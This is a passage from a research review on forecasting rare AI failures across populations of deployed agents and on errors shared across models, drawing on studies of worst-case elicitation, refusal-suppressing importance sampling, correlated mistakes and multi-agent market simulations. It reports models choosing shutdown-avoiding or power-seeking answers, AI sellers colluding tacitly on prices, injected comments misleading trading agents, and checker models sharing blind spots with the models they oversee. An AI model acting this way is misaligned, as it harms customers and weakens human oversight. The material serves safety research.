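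The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was still less than two percentage points.

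Forecasts of behaviour frequency were typically off by a factor of about 6, compared with at least 2,000 for the baseline. Forecasts of aggregate risk, which used 1,000 test requests to predict up to 500,000 later ones, were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for the baseline. The models were 2024 versions of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since replaced. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many inputs as the test, so going from 1,000 configurations to a million agents would be at the limit of what the researchers checked.

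In one of their experiments, the inputs were system prompts, a simple kind of configuration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of them for assistants in 21 fields, such as sales and medicine, with 15 tones. For each one, the researchers measured how likely the same model was to pick the misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

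The forecasts were less accurate when no system prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In these cases, the average error for the worst prompt rose to 14 points, and forecasts of how many prompts would have this effect were off by a factor of about 11. The baseline was typically off by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Measuring very small probabilities

Forecasting from near misses requires estimating the elicitation probability for every test input, and one run per input gives a very poor estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful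 answer to 74.0% of them.

Since generating 10,000 answers per input takes too much computation for routine use, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling, an established technique for estimating how often rare events occur. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the pattern associated with refusing, and partly remove it. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing it, divided by the altered model's. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

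The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000, even though 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures at that rate. Accuracy for much rarer failures is harder to check, because even 10,000 ordinary samples would seldom include one.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 write 25 versions of almost every request, with the same meaning and no tricks. For one request, the most harmful rewording raised the estimated probability that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. Two operators who give their agents the same instruction in different words could therefore face very different risks.

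The researchers also tested whether their estimates could predict the worst case among unseen requests. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used it to predict the chance that the worst of *n* requests from the other 70% would exceed various levels. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy. Each request had 25 versions and the split was random, so nearly every "unseen" request was a rewording of one in the test set. The calculation also used the observed probabilities without fitting a line to them, so it couldn't have predicted anything worse than the worst request already seen.

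This estimator requires access to the model's weights, so a developer could use it on its own models, but an operator who rents a closed model could not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from small models without step-by-step reasoning, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps.

### When the line misleads

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, ran the most direct later test of the straight-line forecast. They applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to predict the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

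They identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. The line must stay nearly straight far beyond the tested scores, and the test set must include the kinds of input that will score highest in real use. For agents, the second condition is probably harder to meet. Suppose that 1 operator in 5,000 installs a dangerous skill. A random sample of 1,000 configurations has an 82% chance of containing no agents with the skill, while a population of a million has about 200. If the sample contains none, its ten highest scores all come from agents without the skill, and extending the line gives no information about agents with it.

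Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. But it works only for kinds of input that the developer can include in training, so it would not help with a skill that nobody had thought of.

Another approach is to search for extreme behavior while tracking how rare it is at each step. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, start with 1,000 prompts made of semi-random word fragments and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. They then make small changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that makes a response shorter than the shortest of those 100. After three such rounds, the prompts represent the most extreme 1 in 1,000. CONTRA also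 builds on near misses but doesn't track how rare they are. Adding this could turn its search for harmful configurations into an estimate of how common they are.

Eshra and colleagues used this method to estimate that GPT-5.4 would produce more than 20,000 tokens (word fragments) in response to 1.3% of random prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to about 1 in 3,000. Such long responses are more a waste of money than a danger. More importantly, generating the random prompts from a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates for open models by a factor of up to 100. A failure rate therefore depends on how the inputs are chosen as well as on the model, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates in real use.

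### From queries to configurations

Applying these methods to a population of agents means treating each configuration as one input. Jones and colleagues did this for system prompts and multiple-choice questions, but none of these studies tested whether the approach extends to whole configurations, with their memory, tools and add-ons. The elicitation probability would be the chance that an agent with a given configuration causes harm during one run. Estimating it would require running the agent many times on typical tasks with simulated tools.

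Agents also run repeatedly, and one that wakes every half hour runs about 1,440 times in a month. A 1 in 2,000 chance of harm per run would then make harm within the month slightly more likely than not. In the worked example, about 2,150 configurations in a million exceed that per-run chance. We can estimate their number without extrapolating, because about two of the 1,000 tested configurations would also exceed it. But such a small probability is hard to measure, since even 10,000 runs of one configuration would produce only about five failures.

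The monthly figure also treats the runs as independent. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same assumption and states that it fails for agents whose tasks are linked through memory or tools. For example, one bad note in an agent's memory could make every later run more dangerous.

Copied configurations may also make the straight-line forecast unreliable. If 900,000 of a million operators keep the default, about 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen agents will have the same files. The bound from clean tests still holds for the agents now running. But if the ten highest scores all come from copies of one template, they will be almost identical, and the fitted line will wrongly imply that nothing much worse exists. The vendor could do better by sampling distinct configurations and setting *n* to the number of distinct configurations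 in the population, which may be far smaller than the number of agents. It would then have to count the users of each template separately, since the worst configuration might be used by one agent or by 100,000.

A test set of invented configurations may differ from what operators really write. Jones and colleagues generated all their system prompts with one model and one procedure, and real ones are probably messier. OpenAI has shown that real data can help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

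The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The main cause seems to have been a mismatch between the test software and the live product. Realistic inputs are therefore not enough for accurate forecasts if the tools behave differently in the test. The main study also left out business accounts, coding agents and traffic from other companies' software, where many configured agents run. A company that hosts a base model receives the assembled prompt with every request, so it could in principle sample real configurations, but it receives nothing from operators who run downloaded models on their own computers.

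Even a representative sample goes out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI updated the system prompt during that time. Agents that edit their own files also change during use. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, so that a rise in the highest elicitation probabilities can serve as an early warning. For agents, this would mean drawing new configurations each time, because retesting the original files would miss whatever the agents had since written into them.

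These corrections don't account for people who want to cause harm. The forecasts estimate how often operators will create a harmful configuration by accident, but a malicious operator can try many versions and keep the worst. If 1 operator in 10,000 deliberately built a harmful agent, a population of a million would contain 100 such agents, however safe the other agents were.

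## Measurements of errors shared across models and configurations

Researchers have to compare agents' results case by case to find out whether they fail together, since failure rates can't show this. They have mainly used exam questions and programming problems because a computer can mark the answers.

### Agents on one base model

The term "monoculture collapse" comes from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for organisations that run several agents together. These organisations often rely on one agent to catch another's mistakes. If all the agents run on the same base model, they may share its blind spots and miss the same mistake. Their agreement then makes the wrong answer look well supported.

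The institute's hypothetical example is a fraud-detection system with five agents, each with its own job, such as monitoring transactions or scoring risk. Fraudsters discover a phrasing that their shared base model always misreads. All five agents let the transactions through, and the system reports high confidence until human auditors spot the pattern. This can happen without the agents influencing each other or even communicating.

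According to Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, a later explainer, the danger was still largely theoretical in mid-2025. The explainer lists using different prompts, base models and training among the ways to make agents more independent. Prompts are the easiest item on the list to change and the one operators vary most, so it matters a good deal whether varying them makes agents more independent.

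Evidence is mixed on whether changing the prompt makes a model's answers more varied. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* reports that models write less varied book reviews and computer code than their training data would allow, for example by giving only positive reviews to books that divided their readers. Changing the prompt, or the sampling settings that control how randomly each word is chosen, did not solve the problem. But Ganesh points out in *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* that two prompts with similar overall performance can produce very different answers to individual cases. Both can be true, because a model's answers may change a lot between prompts and still stay within a narrow range. Neither result shows whether a second prompt would correct the first one's errors.

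Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this more directly. They had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. One prompt gave only the instruction, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. After discarding programs that failed a few basic tests, they checked whether the remaining faulty programs failed the same further tests. Their score is 0 when two programs share as many failed tests as expected by chance, and rises as they share more.

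The average score was 2.04, well above chance. Pairs of programs written under the same prompt scored only 0.03 higher than pairs written under different prompts, while pairs written by the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs written by different models. Asking for an unconventional solution therefore barely changed which tests a program failed.

These prompts specified a different way of working but not what to look out for. Litvak's phishing prompts did specify that, and they greatly changed how many messages some models let through. An operator's instructions probably make failures more independent when they add or remove a specific check, and probably have little effect when they only change how the agent approaches or describes its work.

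### Agents on different base models

The largest comparison of different models is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It uses 349 models' answers to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and 71 models' answers to about 14,000 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measures how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

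When two models both answered a Helm question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would produce agreement a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Changing providers made surprisingly little difference. With accuracy held equal, two models from one company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm than two models from different companies, a small part of the 27 points by which the average pair exceeded chance. On Hugging Face the difference was 6.6 points, and a shared architecture added another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than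 two average models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

The chance level of one third is too low, however, if some wrong answers are more likely to be chosen than others. Suppose that on every question, three quarters of mistakes go to one option and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Two models that made their mistakes independently would then agree 59% of the time, close to the 60% measured on Helm. The Helm figure shows that models tend to choose the same wrong answers, but not that their faults were copied from one another.

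Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that covers all the questions, including those that only one model got wrong. It builds on the formula

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, the measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model assigned to every option.

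The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models in both studies date from early 2025 or before, so the results may not describe current models. But the trend gives little reason to expect today's more capable models to make less similar mistakes.

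Models that make more similar mistakes can still fail together less often if each model fails less often. Suppose two weak models each fail on 40% of cases with a correlation of 0.2, while two strong ones each fail on 10% with a correlation of 0.5. The weak pair fails together on about 21% of cases and the strong pair on 5.5%. But the strong pair's correlation is a disadvantage when one model is supposed to check the other. When the first fails, the second also fails 55% of the time, whereas an equally accurate independent checker would fail only 10% of the time.

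Shared errors can also bias models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, each judge gave better marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. A vendor that uses one model to approve another's actions therefore can't assume that a model from a different developer will be impartial.

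### Which differences go with separate failures

Some pairs of models have less correlated failures than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to recognise these pairs from their ordinary output. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a compression program, which saves space by storing repeated patterns only once. If two responses take much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, they share a lot of structure.

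Length and the choice of characters also affect compression, so the researchers shuffled the bytes of each response and compressed the shuffled copies too. They kept only the part of the difference between two models that the shuffled copies couldn't explain.

On all ten benchmarks, pairs that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers, with a modest average correlation of −0.216. Differences in meaning didn't predict separate failures after controlling for the compression measure. Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models that differed as much as possible in structure. Majority votes in these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than votes in equally capable groups.

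The comparison was between models, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of personality files on a single model. It does give a reason to distrust obvious differences in style. SOUL.md had a large effect on the length of posts on Moltbook, but length is one of the things Tieman and Markou removed from their measure. The removed part was even associated with more shared errors.

### Independently written programs

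Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer, so a fault in one version does no harm as long as the others don't share it.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment and repeats it with AI. In the original, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have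 if their failures were independent. A small number of fault types, mostly in the geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

Ron and colleagues kept the specification, the 200 tests and the million inputs but replaced the students with coding agents. They had 23 models, running in five agent programs, each write a version in three programming languages. Of the 69 versions, 48 passed the first tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on the million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

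The ratio of 429 to 115 understates the problem. The published counts closely fit a scenario where 18 of the 48 programs all fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 5,406 would then contain at least two of the 18 and fail on all 419 inputs despite voting. These failures alone would average 130.96 per group across all groups, and the researchers report 130.99.

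The main cause was one geometrical mistake. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain the points. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in four of the five agent programs.

Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is still useful because it reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is fair, but more than half of the original average came from a single program that failed 10,469 times, and the other members of a group can easily outvote one bad program. Voting removed nearly all the failures peculiar to one program but did not remove the shared mistake. This suggests that varied configurations can protect a population of agents against an odd mistake in one operator's setup, but not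 against a misunderstanding that most base models share.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of the effect of changing providers, since four of the five agent programs ran only their own company's models. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 65% of pairs from the same agent program failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different agent programs. None of the eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests had any failures. An engineer would have done better to use only Codex than to mix all five agent programs, but with only one specification and one attempt per combination, Codex may simply have suited this task.

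Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much voting helps, using many more problems. A single program was fully correct 88% of the time, and a vote among five was correct 91% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have been correct about 95% of the time, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. The next table shows, for votes among three programs, how the share of the possible gain achieved depended on what the programs had in common.

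| What the three programs have in common | Share of the possible gain when all three share it | Share when they differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 41% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Base model | 27% | 44% |

Using several models helped most. Voting among programs by one model achieved only about a quarter of the gain, even though the programs could still differ in language and prompt. But the best single model, GPT-OSS, was correct 98% of the time, while the strongest pair of models reached 97%. Quality can matter more than variety when one option is clearly better than the rest, as with a well-maintained default configuration.

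Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those at the upper limit of the allowed size. The average score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on ordinary tests to 3.39 on these edge cases. Part of the increase occurred because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. Converted to correlations, the two scores are roughly 0.7 and 0.8. This smaller difference still counts against the hope that varied agents will fail separately in an emergency.

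Programs can also share a fault without failing on the same inputs. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns, yet most made the same basic mistake of looking at totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's contents were arranged. Counting joint failures would miss much of this shared error. An attacker who understood the mistake might be able to build an input that defeats every program that makes it.

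### Hard questions and the choice of baseline

All these studies compare the observed overlap with the overlap expected under independence, but researchers disagree about what independence means. The disagreement arises, for example, when half of all questions are easy, half are hard, and two agents have nothing in common except that both find the hard questions hard.

| Questions | Each agent's chance of failing | Chance that both fail |
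|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 5% | 0.25% |
| Hard half | 45% | 20.25% |
| All questions | 25% | 10.25% |

An analyst who knows only that each of two agents fails on 25% of questions would expect both to fail on 6.25%. The actual figure is 10.25%, which gives a correlation of 0.21 and looks like evidence of a shared fault. An analyst who treats the easy and hard questions separately finds a correlation of zero in the same results, and both calculations are correct.

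*Builder, Defender, Breaker* traces this reasoning to Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, who used it in 1985 to explain why programs written by separate teams fail together. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later showed that the effect can be reversed. If the second agent in the example found the first agent's easy questions hard, and vice versa, both would fail on only 2.25% of questions, which is less than if their failures were independent. A designer should look for this kind of variety.

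*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* applies the argument to the data that Kim and colleagues used. Its method, which comes from exam design, estimates how hard each answer option is and how able each model is. When the analysis accounted for difficulty, the correlations between models shrank a lot, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not a significant explanation because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions. But comparing broad levels of difficulty can miss effects that appear when each answer option has its own difficulty.

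This doesn't show that the models' errors are independent, because the analysis estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will count as hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* demonstrates this with OpenAI's models, which appeared to have almost no excess correlation when analysed on their own. Excess correlation among them emerged as other companies' models were added to the sample, because some of those could answer questions that had previously seemed hard for every model. The study also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

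*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a larger independent study, reached a similar result. Across 395 models, a typical agreement of 0.498 by Goel and colleagues' measure became a correlation of −0.018 after an adjustment for difficulty. On 1,500 new questions given to ten models, a small link of 0.068 remained between models of different families. The study appeared on a website, and its published data are not detailed enough for others to repeat the whole analysis. If the remaining link can be read as a correlation, the variance formula for large populations implies that a million agents would be equivalent to only about 15 independent ones.

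The right baseline for judging the risk from a population of agents depends on whether they face the same cases at the same time. If a million agents like the two in the example each answer their own randomly chosen question, about 250,000 will fail, and the total will rarely differ from that by more than about a thousand. If they all answer the same hard question, about 450,000 will fail together. The agents' errors are equally independent in both situations once the difficulty is known, but only the second produces a surge of failures.

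Adjusting for difficulty can help show whether two models share a hidden defect, but it doesn't make a surge in shared errors any smaller. Prompt injection may be hard for every language model in this sense.

### When every model makes the same decision

If all employers or lenders use similar models, some people may be rejected everywhere. But if equally accurate models disagree a lot, a person's outcome depends arbitrarily on which model the decision-maker chose. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested 50 models with four variations of the prompt on six prediction tasks to see which situation is closer to reality.

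The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt made even a single model's predictions somewhat more varied. These results are more encouraging about variety than the programming results. The difference may be that a prediction about a person is often a close call that a small change in wording can alter, while a program with a geometry mistake isn't close to correct.

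The rate of universal rejection depends heavily on how it is defined. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a later study of hiring, counts people as excluded when at least nine of ten models would probably turn them down. If ten independent models each rejected half of all applicants, about 1 applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all ten, but about 11 in 1,000 would be rejected by at least nine. The number of firms and the share of applicants each accepts also affect the rate. When Kim and colleagues had 20 imaginary firms each pick a model at random and interview the quarter of applicants it ranked highest, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Independent rankings would have left out 0.3%. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates by any standard.

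Rejection by every model is also a much stricter condition than a mass failure of agents. A message that fooled 100,000 out of a million agents would be a disaster even if the other 900,000 behaved perfectly. The finding that models rarely all reject the same person is reassuring for someone who needs only one acceptance, but it is little evidence about the risk of mass failure.

### What a new prompt, model or provider adds

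Of the three changes, switching the base model makes failures most independent, though they remain far from fully independent. Changing the prompt has very little effect in programming and somewhat more in predictions about people. These results weaken the claim that giving a million agents on one model different personalities protects against shared failures. Differences in tools, permissions or specific checks might still protect against them, but the studies of shared errors didn't vary these.

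Switching to a model from another provider varies the errors little more than switching models within the same provider. Zinner grouped models by which questions they got wrong and found that the groups had almost nothing to do with which company made them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* offers the plausible explanation that different companies train their models on overlapping collections of public text, and that some of their models descend from the same earlier model or learned from its output.

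It therefore makes more sense to choose models by how much their measured errors overlap than by brand. In the programming study, votes that combined GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the possible gain with three programs and 69% with five, clearly better than the average for mixed models. Pairs of weak models did badly, and for one pair a vote among five programs was worse than a single program. A company that runs its own agents can choose models this way, but nobody chooses the mixture for a whole population. Each operator picks a model for their own reasons, and most of the agents may run on the most popular one.

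These studies counted wrong answers, faulty programs and rejected applicants, and none measured harmful actions. Tieman and Markou leave agents with tools to future work. Zinner comes closest to measuring harmful actions, with a test that gave models severely conflicting instructions. Joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent, which is worrying because prompt injection also works by setting one instruction against another. But the test was designed to be extreme and doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

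Shared harm may be more or less common than shared error. Companies train their models separately to refuse dangerous requests. Similar training methods may leave similar gaps, but if the gaps differ, harmful failures may be more independent than exam errors. Differences in tools and permissions, which play no part in exams, should also make harmful actions more independent.

Measuring shared errors that cause rare harms would take many runs. If two agents each cause harm in 1 case out of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.1, both would cause harm in about 1 case out of 100,000. A researcher would then need around 300,000 paired runs to see three joint failures. It would be easier to start with the roughly 620 harmful actions that the CONTRA search produced. Each came from a known configuration, mostly on Gemma 4. Running the same configuration files on other base models would show how many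 cause harm on every model tested and how many only on the original one.

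## Simulations and experiments with interacting agents

An agent that sells its owner's shares whenever they fall by 5% does no harm on its own. If a hundred thousand agents follow that rule, their sales push the price down further and trigger other agents whose limits are 6% or 7%. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because each one does what its owner wanted.

Interaction can also change the expected number of failures, which correlation alone leaves unchanged. Too many agents can choose the same action, agents can settle on a joint strategy that harms outsiders, or they can copy each other's behaviour. Variety may affect each of these differently.

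### Traders on a single base model

Besides the trading scenarios that gave them the variance floor, Ross and colleagues simulated a market in a single share. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The traders were a mix, in varying proportions, of copies of one language model and traders who bought and sold at random. The copies saw the price and a noisy estimate of the true value.

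The price stayed closer to the true value as the models replaced more of the random traders. Agents that all reach the same accurate judgement quickly correct a mispricing, so sameness was useful here.

The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high and telling agents to trade on a lower one. In a market with only language-model traders, the average gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times that in a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Because the comments also told agents what to do, the test resembles a prompt injection that reaches every trader at once.

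Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers doesn't address the main cause of such failures. In their trading scenarios, pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. This evidence is fairly weak because the 21 pairs came from only seven models. More importantly, each simulated market contained a single family of models, so the study didn't measure the effect of mixing families. In an appendix, they divide the agents' shared behaviour into a part common to one model family and a part common to all agents. Mixing families reduces the first part but not the second, which includes reactions to false news that every agent reads.

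### Varied opinions and varied risk rules

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates mixtures of providers. Its agents manage portfolios of 20 US stocks for many clients, and they follow fixed rules and are not language models. Each agent's opinion of a stock depends partly on a view common to all providers, partly on its own provider and partly on its client. An automatic risk check can then override the opinion. Half the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% of agents halve their holdings when the client's portfolio has fallen more than 15% from its peak.

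Kohli measured how far the agents' own trading pushed the whole market down over five days. With agents managing 5% of the market, the drop exceeded about 1.4% only 1% of the time. The table shows how several changes affected this 1.4% threshold.

| Change | Effect on the extreme five-day fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one with 80% of clients | No measurable change |
| Opinions that depend more on the individual client | 6% larger |
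| Orders spread over five days | 24% smaller |
| A cap on the agents' combined trading | 35% smaller |
| Different risk-rule settings for different agents | 52% smaller |
| The last three together | 63% smaller |

Varied opinions didn't help because an agent that likes one stock usually sells another to buy it. A shared opinion therefore moves money between stocks, which can distort individual prices but rarely lowers all of them. A risk check, by contrast, makes an agent sell everything at once. Ross and colleagues couldn't have seen this difference because their market had only one stock.

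Having more providers reduced the market's fall when false information reached only one of them. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by 1.2–1.3% under both arrangements.

The two studies therefore agree about misinformation that everybody receives but disagree about whether the danger to a market comes from similar opinions. They aren't fully independent, because Kohli's figure for how similar different models' opinions are comes from Ross and colleagues' seven models.

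Timing also mattered. Kohli compared the agents, which check their risk daily and trade at once, with an older type of automated adviser that reviews clients monthly on staggered dates. When opinions were identical, the agents caused extreme falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those the older advisers caused. Part of the difference comes from the staggered dates and part from the older advisers reacting less often.

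Which kind of variety helps depends on the rule that makes the agents sell. When every agent sold in response to volatility, giving them different settings reduced the extreme fall by 65%, while spreading out their orders reduced it by 19%. When every agent sold in response to losses, spreading out their orders reduced the fall by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Kohli's simplified mathematics had suggested the opposite pairing, so a vendor would be unwise to choose between the two methods without a simulation.

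A third study suggests that shared risk limits can also protect traders. *Homogeneous AI Traders, Endogenous Liquidity, and Phase Reversals in Tail Risk* (ICLR 2026) varied how strongly trades move prices and how fast traders learn. More similar traders almost always crowded into the same positions, but their worst losses weren't always larger. When trades moved prices strongly and traders learned quickly, a burst of volatility triggered everyone's risk limits at once, cutting positions so sharply that greater similarity reduced the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

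The ICLR study also looked separately at three things traders might share. Sharing signals mainly made periods of market stress last longer, sharing a learning rule mainly made them more frequent, and sharing only a risk model had comparatively little effect. The last finding is hard to reconcile with Kohli, where varying the settings of the risk rules helped more than any other single change in the table. The results may differ because the ICLR study measured traders' losses, while Kohli measured how far the agents pushed prices down. Selling early may limit the seller's losses but still lower the price for everyone else.

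All these results depend on how the modellers defined similarity. In *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets*, Qiu and Han (2026) propose that agents that disagree in calm markets may still converge under stress if they process market data in similar ways, but this is still a hypothesis.

### Variety and price collusion

Agents that set prices for competing sellers can learn to keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. Each agent's operator benefits, but customers pay more. Because this harm requires coordination, variety among the agents should reduce it.

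Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested price collusion between pairs of AI sellers, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents prompted to maximise profit over a long horizon raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one agent's prompt specified a short horizon instead, and 7% when one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices. These differences in configuration reduced the harm without any change of base model.

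However, the result for different horizons may have little to do with variety. Two agents with short horizons didn't raise prices at all, so the mixed pair's 10% increase is close to the average of 0% and 22%. Replacing one colluding agent with a less collusive one would probably have roughly this effect even if variety itself had none. A difference in model size didn't help. When a larger model competed with a smaller one, the larger led, the smaller followed, and prices still rose by 21%.

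In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) varied the base model and kept the prompt the same. Four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, set prices for 200 periods. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. The table shows how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

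| Models in the market | Gain captured | Average of the same models' single-model markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini and GPT | 35% | 29% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −11% | 4% |
| All four | 2% | 40% |

Mixing models increased collusion in some markets and reduced it in others. Gemini always opened with a price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. It lowered its price quickly but settled higher than the other models, so sellers using those models could slightly undercut it and take more of the profit. Claude opened at 2.50 and followed its rivals down. The effect of mixing on prices therefore depended on which model set the starting point and how the others responded.

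Only the market with all four models captured significantly less of the gain than its single-model average, and this result is uncertain after correcting for seven comparisons (p = 0.12). Sellers can also capture little of the gain when prices are high. GPT sellers on their own charged an average of 2.62 and lost profit because customers left. Prices in the four-model market were low, averaging 1.41, compared with about 2.08 across the four single-model markets and a competitive price of 1.33.

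### When agents need to match or to differ

Thinking alike helps two agents that have to choose the same meeting place without contacting each other, but not two agents looking for an uncrowded place. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared these situations in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, using 16 models and 301 people. They asked participants to name any example from topics such as cities, colours and months, 12 in all, and changed only what earned the reward.

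| What earned the reward | Two people agreed | Two copies of one model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| The same answer as the other player | 31% | 72% |
| A different answer | 4% | 27% |

The models shifted their choices toward whichever behavior was rewarded, but they were much better at matching than at differing. One model, Gemma 3, agreed with its own copies 93% of the time even when rewarded for disagreeing.

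The 27% match rate is the average popularity of the answer the first agent chooses, so the most popular answer must attract at least 27% of the agents. If a million agents on a typical model all tried to avoid each other, at least 270,000 would make the same choice. Two people match only 4% of the time, so the most popular answer among people can attract no more than 20% of them, since two people would both choose a 20% answer 4% of the time. The agents' clustering is worrying for large populations that book appointments, pick a server or look for an underpriced stock.

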